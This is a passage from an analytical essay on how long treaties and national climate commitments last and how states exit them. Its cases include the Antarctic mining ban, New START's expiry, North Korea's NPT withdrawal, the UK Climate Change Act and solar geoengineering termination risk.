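Koremenos's main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which raised prices by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing harvests wanted shares that could change. They settled on an agreement with a limited term. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Each agreement expired, but co-operation lasted about 25 years. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* offers a general reason for the African position. A state that expects to become more powerful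 gives up future bargaining strength if it accepts terms that are costly to leave.

The wider sample fits this account. Koremenos rates 60 per cent of the agreements as facing high uncertainty, and those are more likely to have a time limit. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) finds that states also use time limits more when they are risk-averse, and less when renegotiation is costly. Renegotiation is also less useful when outside events make it hard to tell how well an agreement is working, a problem that *Loosening the ties that bind* (2001) calls noise. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the existing legal and institutional setting also significantly influences the duration states choose.

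The findings show when states choose time limits, but not whether a given treaty would have achieved more with a different term. The sample includes many routine economic deals. A long-term target needs rules that last longer than a coffee quota, because investors must judge whether a limit will still apply in thirty years. Frequent renegotiation also creates the hold-up problem that Harstad described, in which countries invest too little before the next round of talks. The Montreal Protocol has no end date but lets the parties adjust its limits, which avoids some of this problem.

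A permanent treaty may also demand very little. Koremenos suggests that the coffee agreements arguably changed American policy more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did. A treaty's duration can still matter a great deal to governments. They were still negotiating the duration of the Non-Proliferation Treaty six years after talks began (Koremenos 2016, conclusion).

### Antarctica after 2048

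The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, though people often describe it as a 50-year ban. Governments adopted it in 1991 as part of the Madrid Protocol, an environmental agreement that took effect on 14 January 1998. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* traces the misconception to a clause that allows a review conference after 50 years.

Until 2048, lifting the ban requires the agreement of every consultative party, meaning every country with a vote in running Antarctica. After that, any one of them can call a conference to review the protocol. The text of Article 25, published in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*, sets these conditions for lifting the ban there:

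- A majority of the parties must vote for the change, including three-quarters of the countries that were consultative parties in 1991. There were 26 of these, so at least 20 must agree.
- Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must then ratify it, including all 26 from 1991.
- A binding legal regime must exist for deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

Each of the 26 therefore keeps a veto after 2048. The main changes are that a country can force a discussion and may gain a new way to leave. If a conference adopts a change that has not taken effect within three years, any party can give notice and leave the protocol two years later. No country could leave this way before 2053, and none could do so alone, because the exit depends on a conference vote that seven of the 26 could block.

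The clause was a concession to the United States, which did not want a permanent ban with no exit. The United States has since helped defend the ban. At a meeting in Helsinki in 2023, the consultative parties adopted a resolution reaffirming that the ban "does not expire in 2048 or any other year", as the American embassy told Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news outlet.

In June 1988, shortly before they agreed to ban mining in Antarctica, governments adopted a convention that would have allowed some mining under controls. Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign, France joined it in proposing a ban, and the convention never took effect. If companies had already been mining, a ban would have faced opposition from owners with money to lose. The ban has lasted partly because mining there is not yet commercially attractive, so its record is weak evidence that it would survive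 if mining became very profitable.

### The end of New START

New START took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. The two countries extended it two days before it was due to end in 2021, using their only extension.

The treaty also let either party leave if extraordinary events threatened its "supreme interests", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Neither party left, but Russia announced in early 2023 that it was suspending its participation, and both countries stopped exchanging data. Compliance with the limits held up better than monitoring did. American officials found that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of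 2024, but saw no large-scale breach (the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*).

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. A few days later Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The American government wants a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and addresses China's growing arsenal, but China has refused to negotiate reductions at this stage (Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

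China has little reason to agree to new limits, since it has over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. When the three countries' leaders met in November 2026, they agreed on dialogue to reduce nuclear risks but not on new limits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026).

Neither country was penalized, but each lost the other's legal promise and the right to inspect the other's forces. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both could nearly double their deployed arsenals if they loaded every missile and bomber to capacity, though it thinks this highly unlikely. The United States could put weapons on its bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to its submarines would take many months.

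The coffee agreements and New START show how much the renewal of a fixed-term agreement depends on relations between the parties when it expires. Coffee producers and buyers still wanted a deal each time, whereas New START ran out during the war in Ukraine. An indefinite term might not have saved it, since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and neither had an end date. But a government that wants to leave a permanent treaty has to act and give its reasons, while New START ended on its set date without either government having to do anything.

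### North Korea's departure

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea first gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that its 1993 notice had already used up the three months (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Chronology*).

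Other governments had little legal basis for stopping North Korea's withdrawal. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, explains that each party decides for itself whether its supreme interests are at risk, and that no body is assigned to judge whether it decided in good faith. North Korea's failure to give the required notice did not necessarily make the withdrawal invalid. The notice requirement is worded as a promise, so breaking it might only entitle a harmed state to compensation. If valid, the withdrawal also ended the agreement that gave inspectors access to North Korean plants.

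Governments have avoided deciding whether North Korea has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). At the 2005 review conference, the chair held the country's nameplate aside. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) explains why. Accepting the withdrawal and doing nothing would suggest that a state may build up a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave, but if governments punish North Korea, they have to explain why a state should suffer for using a right the treaty gives it. Some governments have proposed that departing states return nuclear equipment and material they received from abroad. That would have done little to stop North Korea, which had its own uranium and expertise, but it could deter a country that depends on imports.

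The heaviest penalties on North Korea came later, for what it did outside the treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009, and added more after later tests. In 2017 the country's economy shrank by 3.5 per cent, according to South Korea's central bank (Winter (2018), in *N. Korean GDP contracted by 3.5 percent in 2017*). Exports fell by almost 40 per cent, to $1.8 billion (CNN (2018)). The sanctions did not make North Korea disarm. In August 2026 South Korea's defence minister put its arsenal at around 80 to 120 warheads, while President Trump had put it at 57 (CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026)).

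### Leaving the landmine ban

The 1997 landmine ban treaty forbids its parties to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines. It has no end date, and a party can leave on six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined, and they cited the growing threat from Russia since it invaded Ukraine.

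The treaty imposed no penalty on the states that withdrew. Other parties and humanitarian groups criticized them, and they have to pay for any new mines. Finland did not finish destroying its stock of about a million mines until 2015.

If a departing party is engaged in an armed conflict when the six-month notice period ends, the treaty continues to bind it until the conflict is over. Ukraine therefore announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and several other parties objected that the treaty does not allow suspension. The clause stops governments from dropping the ban when they are most tempted to use mines, but it may also encourage a government that fears war to leave while it is still at peace.

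### American withdrawals from the climate treaties

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Parties could not give notice of withdrawal during the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave, but it did not formally leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. President Biden brought it back on 19 February 2021, so the first absence lasted 107 days.

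By Trump's second term, the three-year bar had expired. The government gave notice on 27 January 2025 and left a year later, with almost three years of the presidential term remaining. The same clause had therefore delayed the first exit for nearly a whole term but the second for only a year. A permanent four-year notice period would guarantee a presidential election before any American exit took effect, but it might also make the Senate or a cautious president less willing to join.

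On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the UN climate convention as well. That also requires a year's notice, so the country will remain a party until at least January 2027. Until it leaves, it must still meet the convention's general duties, such as reporting its emissions. Rejoining the convention may be harder than rejoining the Paris Agreement, which Biden did without a vote in Congress. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rely on that vote to rejoin.

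Neither treaty penalises a state for leaving. The United States can no longer vote on how the Paris Agreement works, and it will lose its vote at the climate COP if it leaves the convention. Its withdrawal also gives other governments an excuse to do less. The United States will still have duties under customary law to prevent serious harm to the climate, on the International Court of Justice's reading.

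In all these cases, the treaty itself imposed little penalty for leaving, and any serious consequences came from how other states reacted. When a state can leave with little penalty, penalties for breach can achieve less. If Arland would lose 50 by breaching a limit but only 5 by withdrawing, it has a strong reason to withdraw instead of breaching.

### May one generation bind the next?

Making exit harder helps a promise last, but it also gives people in the past more power over people in the present. Thomas Jefferson objected to such power in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, and Thomas Paine did so in *Rights of Man* in 1791. Applied to treaties, their argument runs roughly as follows:

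1. A law has authority over people only if they consent to it.
2. People cannot consent before they are born, and their ancestors cannot consent for them.
3. A treaty therefore has no authority over a later generation unless that generation accepts it.

Jefferson calculated from tables of life expectancy that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that time. He applied the same limit to public debts. Paine, attacking the claim that the English Parliament of 1688 had bound the nation for ever, mocked the "vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave".

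Madison, replying in February 1790, objected to the first premise by pointing out that the living inherit improvements as well as burdens. If one generation borrows to build something that mainly benefits the next, it seems fair for the next to help pay. Ozone protection fits this argument, since people in 2066 will benefit from limits that governments adopted in the 1980s and 1990s. But people who receive a benefit they never asked for do not obviously have a duty to accept every condition attached to it.

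Madison disputed the second premise, arguing that people tacitly consent to a law when they could repeal it and do not. Paine agreed that old laws stay in force through such consent. Jefferson had anticipated this reply and thought it inadequate, because organised interests and inertia can block repeal even when most people want it.

For treaties, the strength of Madison's reply depends on the exit clause. A government can leave the Paris Agreement on a year's notice, so staying looks like consent. The reply is much weaker for the Antarctic ban, where a single country can stop the others from changing the rule. International law treats a state as the same legal person whoever governs it. This explains why a new government inherits old treaties, but it does not show that the inheritance is just.

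### Precommitment

Defenders of lasting rules often compare them to precommitment, in which people restrict their own future choices for their own good. The philosopher Jon Elster made the idea famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. A government that knows it will be tempted to grant its industry a waiver might sign a treaty for the same reason.

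Elster later thought he had pushed the comparison between constitutions and Ulysses too far. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he stressed that people who write constitutions often want to bind others rather than themselves. Unlike Ulysses, someone born fifty years after a treaty neither chose to be bound nor benefited from it.

Precommitment therefore supports a treaty that helps a later government pursue aims it shares with the government that signed it, as in Kydland and Prescott's model. A treaty that Urpelainen's green government signs to restrain a brown successor may also be a good one, but self-control cannot justify it, because the successor has different aims.

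In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the political theorist Stephen Holmes argued that earlier generations can help later ones by settling some questions for them. Inherited rules can give people powers they would otherwise lack, much as the rules of chess make it possible to play chess. If each generation had to agree from scratch on how to hold elections, it might never get around to governing.

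This is a good argument for lasting procedures, such as a fixed voting rule or a duty to report. It is harder to apply to a permanent ban on a particular substance or activity, because a ban settles what later people may do rather than how they will decide. The argument can still justify such a ban if the activity would destroy their ability to decide, as a nuclear war might.

### Binding successors and protecting them

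A rule protects later generations when it restricts what people alive now may do to them, and binds them when it restricts what they may choose. Many treaties do both, but protecting and binding need different justifications. In 2026, the ban on Antarctic mining stops the present generation from damaging a continent that others will inherit, but the veto over lifting it will still exist in 2060, when it will restrict those heirs.

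Jefferson's principle that the dead have no right to govern the living also supports protecting later generations. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, which means that they may use it but must not ruin it for those who come after. By the same reasoning, the living have no obvious right to use up what their successors will need.

The international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss argued that each generation should conserve the diversity of the resources it inherited, so that later generations have comparable options for solving their problems and pursuing their own values (*In Fairness to Future Generations*, 1989). Today's generation can do this without knowing what people in 2100 will want, except that they will probably want a choice.

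It is philosophically difficult to say who benefits when a policy protects later generations. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that major policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people exist. If the present generation uses up a resource, the people who later suffer from the shortage might never have been born under a more careful policy, so it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. Parfit took this to show that morality cannot rest only on harm to particular people, not that the depletion is harmless. A duty to protect later generations can still hold if it concerns how well people will live, whoever they turn out to be.

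In September 2024, governments adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations by consensus as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The declaration commits them in general terms to safeguard the needs and interests of generations that do not yet exist, but it is not legally binding. They plan to review it at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. A 1997 UNESCO declaration asked present generations to make every effort to leave later ones "full freedom of choice" over their political, economic and social systems. That wording could support a ban on irreversible damage, but it also counts against a ban that later generations cannot lift.

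### Mistaken bans and irreversible permissions

Mistakes are a problem for both sides of the argument. An unnecessary ban deprives later generations of benefits because of the fears of people who have since died. Later generations may be formally free to change a law that permitted something disastrous, but that freedom is worth little if nobody can undo the harm.

Suppose governments are considering a technology that has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it brings benefits of 10 a year. If it is harmful, it does damage of 30 a year. They will learn which after ten years, whether they permit it or not. Over fifty years, with later years counting as much as earlier ones, their choices have these average values:

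| Decision | Average value |
|---|---|
| Permit it, and stop after ten years if it proves harmful | 0.8 × 500 − 0.2 × 300 = 340 |
| Ban it for ten years, then permit it if it proves safe | 0.8 × 400 = 320 |
| Permit it, with no way of stopping it later | 0.8 × 500 − 0.2 × 1,500 = 100 |
| Ban it, with no way of lifting the ban | 0 |

If governments can stop the technology later, they do slightly better to permit it now. If they cannot, a temporary ban is worth more than three times as much as permission, provided their successors can lift it. If the technology proves safe but successors have less than about a 31 per cent chance of lifting the ban, irreversible permission has the higher average value.

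The case for waiting also depends on governments learning whether the technology is safe. If a ban prevents the research that would reveal this, they will face the same gamble after ten years with only forty years of benefits left, and waiting will have reduced its value from 100 to 80. The Antarctic mining ban exempts scientific research, so its parties can keep learning about the continent.

A ban that governments can lift may still do permanent harm. If it delays a vaccine, repealing it later will not help those who died waiting. Minerals under the Antarctic ice, by contrast, will still be there if a later generation decides that the mining ban was a mistake. The case for caution is therefore stronger for Antarctic mining than for many medical technologies, where people can die from either delay or haste.

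These comparisons suggest that a rule should be harder to lift when lifting it would allow something irreversible. Paine's objection still counts against giving any one country a permanent veto, because that country could stop even an overwhelming majority of a later generation from correcting a mistaken ban. The Antarctic parties could have required three-quarters of the consultative parties to ratify a change without requiring all 26 original ones to do so. That would have made it easier to end a ban that no longer served its purpose, but also easier for a later majority to start mining and cause damage that the next generation could not repair.

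## Anchoring a treaty goal in national law and politics

Most treaties are easy to leave, so holding a government to a long-term target depends largely on domestic law and politics. Parliament can write the target into national law, courts can enforce it, and an independent body can make some decisions in place of ministers. A government can also try to change who gains and loses from the target so that fewer people want to abandon it.

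### The UK Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 was the first national law with legally binding emissions targets. Two Friends of the Earth campaigners drafted the original bill, and the Labour government resisted it until the Conservative leader, David Cameron, backed it. 465 MPs voted for it, and only five Conservatives voted against. In 2019, a Conservative government strengthened the 2050 target from an 80 per cent cut to net zero. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) counts 69 countries with similar framework laws, up from four in 2008.

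The Act requires a series of carbon budgets up to 2050, each a legal limit on emissions over five years. Ministers must set each budget 12 years ahead. In June 2026 the energy secretary proposed a seventh budget of 535 million tonnes for 2038–2042, about 87 per cent below 1990 levels (Miliband (2026)). That allows an average of 107 million tonnes a year, compared with emissions of 407 million in 2025. Britain will hold at least two general elections before the budget begins.

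The Act also obliges ministers to explain how they will meet a limit set 12 years ahead, because the limit would do little if they could ignore it for the first ten. In July 2022 the High Court ruled the plan for the sixth budget unlawful because it lacked detail, and in May 2024 it ruled the replacement unlawful too. The court could not write a plan itself, because the Act leaves the choice of policies to the government.

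The Climate Change Committee, an independent panel of experts, recommends the level of each budget and reports on progress every year. The government must respond, but ECIU's *Analysis* points out that it can set a budget higher or lower than the committee recommends.

Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and is well on track for the fourth. According to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), emissions are now half their 1990 level. The Act did not cause all of this reduction, since cheaper renewable energy and the closure of old industrial plants also lowered emissions. Almost half of the reduction since 2008 came from electricity supply, which now produces only 7 per cent of emissions. Further cuts will have to come mainly from cars, heating, factories and farms.

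Britain is more likely to miss its international pledge than its domestic carbon budgets. Under the Paris Agreement, it promised to cut emissions by 68 per cent by 2030. The Climate Change Committee estimates that policies carrying no more than moderate risk would cut them by 60 per cent, and the government's own plan also falls short of the pledge. Parliament set the budgets up to 2032 before it adopted the net-zero target, so ministers can meet every legal limit in force in 2030 and still miss the pledge.

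The political agreement behind the Act has broken down. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it. Claire Coutinho, their energy spokesperson, said it "creates this very rigid budget" and pushes ministers into decisions that make people poorer (The Independent). Eighteen months earlier, as energy secretary, she had affirmed the government's "unwavering commitment" to the same targets. Reform UK, which Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) describes as a major force in British politics, also campaigns against net zero.

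The sixth carbon budget passed in 2021 without a full debate in the House of Commons. The seventh passed on 24 June 2026 by 329 votes to 93, and every Conservative and Reform MP who voted opposed it (TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026)). A day earlier, the House of Lords had voted 61 to 60 to express regret about it (UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026)).

### The German ruling

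In Germany, a court forced parliament to plan further ahead. The country's 2019 climate law required a 55 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, with yearly limits up to that date, but put off decisions about later years. Several groups of complainants, many of them young, challenged it. In March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court held that part of the law was unconstitutional. Its reasoning ran roughly as follows:

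1. The constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, also for future generations. Parliament had given this duty a measurable content by writing the Paris temperature goal into the climate law.
2. A temperature goal leaves a limited amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit. Government advisers put Germany's share at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards.
3. The limits up to 2030 would use up most of that share. Less than 1 billion tonnes would remain, or roughly two years of emissions at the 2030 rate.
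4. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so such abrupt cuts after 2030 could restrict nearly every freedom that the constitution protects.
5. The state must therefore spread the burden fairly over time, which means planning the later cuts early enough for people to prepare.

Jefferson and Paine objected to laws by which one generation restricts the next. The Court argued that a generation can also restrict its successors by postponing what it has to do.

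The judges gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out what would happen after 2030, but did not order deeper cuts before 2030. Parliament went further within a few months, raising the 2030 target to 65 per cent, adding a target of 88 per cent for 2040 and bringing climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. The ruling was probably not the only reason, since an election was due that September and the European Union had just raised its own target.

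Courts elsewhere could not necessarily do the same. The German judges had a constitutional duty to enforce and the power to strike down legislation, which British judges lack. The German Court's argument also depends on the figure of 6.7 billion tonnes, which the advisers calculated by dividing the world's remaining emissions by population. Sharing them differently would give Germany more or less time, and the Court acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain.

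### Why climate has no central bank

Sprinz and Tørstad describe Stone's (2009) argument for delegating long-term problems to risk-averse experts and institutions, because the people most exposed to the harm often have little power to prevent it.

In 2006 Cameron called for an independent body that could adjust Britain's climate targets itself. The Labour government refused, and the committee it set up could only advise.

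Differences between monetary and climate policy may explain why governments so rarely delegate climate decisions. A central bank works mainly through one instrument, the interest rate, and politicians can see within a few years whether inflation is near its goal. A climate authority with comparable power would need a say over fuel taxes, building rules, car standards and farming. Its decisions would determine which industries close and which households pay, and people might not know for decades whether it had chosen well. Ministers don't want to answer to voters for such decisions when they didn't make them, and voters have a fair claim to a say in them.

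Some researchers doubt that politics is the problem. Sprinz and Tørstad cite Bernstein and Hoffmann (2025), who warn that treating climate policy as a technical matter can entrench the use of fossil fuels, because it takes the conflict with fossil fuel owners off the agenda. Narrower bodies, such as a bank for clean investment or an agency that buys carbon removals, might be easier to accept, but researchers know little about which could survive a hostile government.

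### Creating supporters

A policy can also last because people come to depend on it. Dutch households with solar panels could offset the electricity they generated in summer against what they used in winter, when prices are higher. Panels had become much cheaper by 2023, but parliament kept the subsidy that year because so many people had already invested. Delfgaauw and Swank (2025) use the case to argue that a policy can sustain itself once a majority has invested. If only a minority invests, the government may have to offer a formal guarantee, as Germany did by fixing renewable energy prices for twenty years, or it may do nothing.

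In late 2024 the Dutch parliament voted to end the subsidy from 2027, so its users had only delayed the change.

Green jobs may also create supporters. *Climate Politics in the United States* (Bombardini, Finan and colleagues, 2025) combined local voting records from 2000 to 2020 with data on employment and candidates' positions, and found that growth in green jobs increased the Democratic share of the vote. A government that expects this effect has a reason to build clean industries early, while Sprinz and Tørstad point out that a government opposed to climate policy has a reason to withhold support from them.

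### Compensating losers

The studies of Spanish coal towns and Milan's car ban, mentioned earlier, tested how compensation affects votes. In October 2018 Spain's Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close most of the country's remaining coal mines. The agreement offered miners early retirement and retraining, and promised investment in their towns.

*How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2024) compares changes in the Socialist vote in mining municipalities with changes in similar places without mines, to separate the effect of the agreement from the national swing. If the party gained 6 points in towns without mines and 8 in mining towns, for example, the estimated effect would be 2 points. The actual estimate was a gain of about 1.8 percentage points. The researchers also checked whether mining towns had already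 been moving towards the Socialists, and interviewed people about the agreement.

Milan's city government began banning older, more polluting cars from most of the city in 2019. The rules drew fairly arbitrary lines between models, so some people's cars were banned while very similar ones were not. Colantone and colleagues surveyed both groups of owners in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (2024). Owners of banned cars were 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega, a populist party that had opposed the ban. They had not become less concerned about the environment. Those who received compensation from local government were no more likely to switch to Lega than people whose cars were unaffected.

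Together the studies suggest that voters punish uncompensated losses more than climate policy itself. But neither government assigned compensation at random. Milan's recipients had to qualify and apply, so they may already have differed from other owners. In Spain, the unions helped negotiate the terms, and their involvement may have mattered as much as the money. Spain's mining industry had once employed close to 100,000 people, but few miners were left by 2018, so compensating them cost far less than paying every driver or every household with a gas boiler would.

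Money may not win over everyone either. Caló's *When the Green Transition Climate Policy Fuels Backlash* summarises a study which found that German workers in carbon-intensive jobs have moved towards far-right parties. Job loss and economic insecurity do not seem to be the main reason. If these workers resent a loss of social standing, redundancy payments will not restore it.

### Which states keep long-term promises

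In their review, Sprinz and Tørstad find that the states with the clearest advantage are those with high capacity, whose governments can pass and carry out short-term policies that fit their long-term goals.

The evidence on democracy is mixed. In theory, elections, independent courts and a free press should make it harder to break a promise quietly. Democracies do adopt more climate laws and join more treaties on average. Their results are less consistent:

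- Bayer and Urpelainen (2016) found that democracies were much more likely to guarantee prices for renewable energy.
- Sanford (2023) found more deforestation where elections were competitive and after countries became democratic.
- Mahdavi and colleagues (2022) studied fuel taxes and subsidies in 157 countries and found that changes followed the government's need for revenue, not its type of regime.
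- Von Stein (2022) found better environmental outcomes where civil liberties were strong, but worse ones where elections were free and fair.

Von Stein's result suggests that democracy combines features with opposite effects. Courts and campaigners can hold a government to a long-term promise, while a close election gives it a reason to please voters now. DiLorenzo and Stone (2022) found that democratic leaders in their final permitted term signed fewer environmental treaties, so freeing politicians from re-election does not necessarily make them more far-sighted.

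Electoral rules may matter too. Finnegan (2022) found that countries with proportional representation, and with close co-operation between industry and the state, invested more in climate policy. One explanation is that their politicians are better protected from a sudden backlash and can bargain with the firms that must pay. Close co-operation can also give polluters a way to block change. In Finland, according to Vesa and colleagues (2020), a narrow group of business interests works with sympathetic ministries to shape policy.

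These studies mostly measure laws, taxes or outcomes over a few years. Most evaluations of climate policies cover only five to fifteen years, too short a period to show which kinds of state keep a promise for a generation.

### When the consensus breaks down

One objection to all these anchors is that they hold only while most politicians want them to. New Zealand modelled its climate law on Britain's, with legal targets and an independent commission. In October 2025 its government decided to weaken the 2050 target for methane, most of which comes from farm animals, from a cut of 24–47 per cent to 14–24 per cent, although the commission had recommended a tougher target. Germany kept its national targets after the 2021 ruling, but in 2024 it abolished the binding yearly limits for individual sectors, which its transport ministry had repeatedly missed.

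An anchor makes retreat harder and more visible, even if it can't prevent it. President Trump could abandon the American net-zero target without asking Congress because Congress had never written it into law. A British government would have to pass a bill repealing the Climate Change Act through both Houses. The barrister Estelle Dehon told Carbon Brief that repeal without similar new commitments would breach the climate treaties. Britain's trade agreement with the European Union also contains rules against weakening climate protection. A private member's bill to repeal the Act was before the Commons in September 2026 (UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026)), but such bills rarely pass without the government's support.

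A party that retreats from a target may also lose votes. Research described in the University of Manchester's *Abandoning net zero could backfire on Labour, new research warns* suggests that Labour could lose supporters to the Greens if it weakened net zero to attract Reform voters.

Governments can also weaken a policy without changing the target, and an independent committee makes this easier to notice. The British government's October 2025 plan projected slower emissions cuts from transport and buildings than the previous plan, and the Climate Change Committee reported this to Parliament. In November 2026 the committee publicly warned ministers against loosening the rules on electric vehicle sales (Climate Change Committee's *Carbon budgets, targets and progress*).

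Even a modest legal obstacle to dropping a target can make the target much more likely to last several decades. Suppose each new government in Arland has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to drop a target, and seven governments will hold office before it falls due. Without a national law, the target has about a 21 per cent chance of surviving them all (0.8 to the power of 7). If a law stops half of the attempts to drop it, the chance rises to about 48 per cent (0.9 to the power of 7).

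The calculation assumes that the law works equally well against every government. It would probably deter a government that hoped to retreat from the target unnoticed, but it is less likely to deter a party that won an election by promising repeal. Such a party already has a mandate and perhaps a majority, and it wants its voters to see the target removed.

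## Long-term rules for climate engineering and biotechnology

A country that falls behind on cutting emissions can make deeper cuts later, but mistakes with some newer technologies are harder to recover from. Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), would cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. Mirror life would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life.

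Nobody has used solar geoengineering on a large scale or made a mirror organism, but a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. In late 2026 the rules are uneven, and none of the three has a worldwide treaty of its own:

| | Solar geoengineering | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Disrupted regional climates, and rapid warming if a large programme stops | Errors that descendants inherit | An organism that natural defences may not stop |
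| Existing rule | Decisions under the biodiversity convention | National bans and one European treaty | Recommendations from scientists and advisory bodies |
| Legal force | Weak | Binding in many countries | None |
| Review or end date | None | Usually none | None |
| Weak point | Nobody has the job of deciding when the conditions for use are met | Clinics can move to permissive countries | Scientists disagree about where forbidden research begins |

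### Why the cooling needs upkeep

In the best-studied method of solar geoengineering, aircraft would spray reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way for a year or two. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification*, lasting cooling of about 1°C would take roughly as much sulphur dioxide every year as Mount Pinatubo released in its 1991 eruption, the largest of its kind in 140 years.

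The particles fall out of the air within a year or so, but much of the carbon dioxide they offset stays for centuries. Someone would have to keep replacing them, in growing amounts if countries kept emitting more carbon dioxide than they removed. Even a programme meant only to hold warming at 1.5°C until emissions cuts took effect might have to run for more than 100 years. Nobody could say at the outset exactly how long, because that would depend on later governments' climate policies.

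### Termination shock

In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) define termination shock as a rapid and substantial rise in global temperature after solar geoengineering stops. It can happen only if the cooling was large, stopped suddenly and did not resume for a long time.

If the most extra warming that would be acceptable is 0.2°C a decade, a climate engineering programme that provided no more than 0.4°C of cooling could stop overnight, because about half of the temperature response to a sudden change arrives within ten years. Suddenly stopping a programme that offset 1°C would add about 0.5°C in the first decade, on top of the warming from new emissions. Phasing it out at 0.2°C a decade would take 50 years.

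An interrupted programme could restart before the interruption did much harm. About 92 per cent of the particles would still be in the air after a month, and more than half after eight months. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* cites a study in which a one-year interruption reduced the cooling by 20 per cent, but the cooling soon recovered.

Estimates for a permanent stop to SRM are more alarming. The University of Exeter estimates that temperatures would rise by 1 to 2°C within a couple of decades if greenhouse gas levels were still high. *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* (Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that put the rate at 0.13 to 0.76°C a year, with the warming that SRM had masked returning in five to eight years. According to research cited by SRM360, species would have to migrate almost three times as fast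 as under moderate warming to stay in a suitable habitat. But most simulations assume that a very large programme stops suddenly and permanently, which Parker and Irvine regard as the most extreme case.

Parker and Irvine think the risk is manageable. They estimate that even a very large programme would cost about $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run, so several countries could afford backup aircraft. To cause a shock, terrorists would have to disable hundreds of planes at many airfields and keep them out of action for months.

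Estrada and colleagues are much less confident. In their model, the chance that warming sets off a catastrophe, such as the collapse of a major ocean current, is

1 / (1 + e^(−2(δ − 8))),

where δ is the rate of warming divided by a "safe" rate of 0.015°C a year. At 0.04°C a year, roughly what a 50-year phase-out of 1°C might produce on top of other warming, the chance is close to zero. At 0.13°C a year, the bottom of the range above, it is about 79 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that their calibration is speculative, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they show why the speed of an exit could matter more than the exit itself.

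In the model, solar geoengineering is worth using only if the world also cuts emissions sharply, the risk of failure is extremely low and the phase-out is gradual. Estrada and colleagues find this paradoxical, because governments are most likely to want solar geoengineering after failing to co-operate on emissions, yet they would then have to co-operate for generations to maintain it.

### An invitation with no end date

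The nearest thing to a global rule on geoengineering is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose parties include almost every country except the United States. The parties invited governments to prevent any geoengineering that could affect biodiversity "until there is an adequate scientific basis" for it and the risks have been properly considered, with an exception for small-scale research in a controlled setting.

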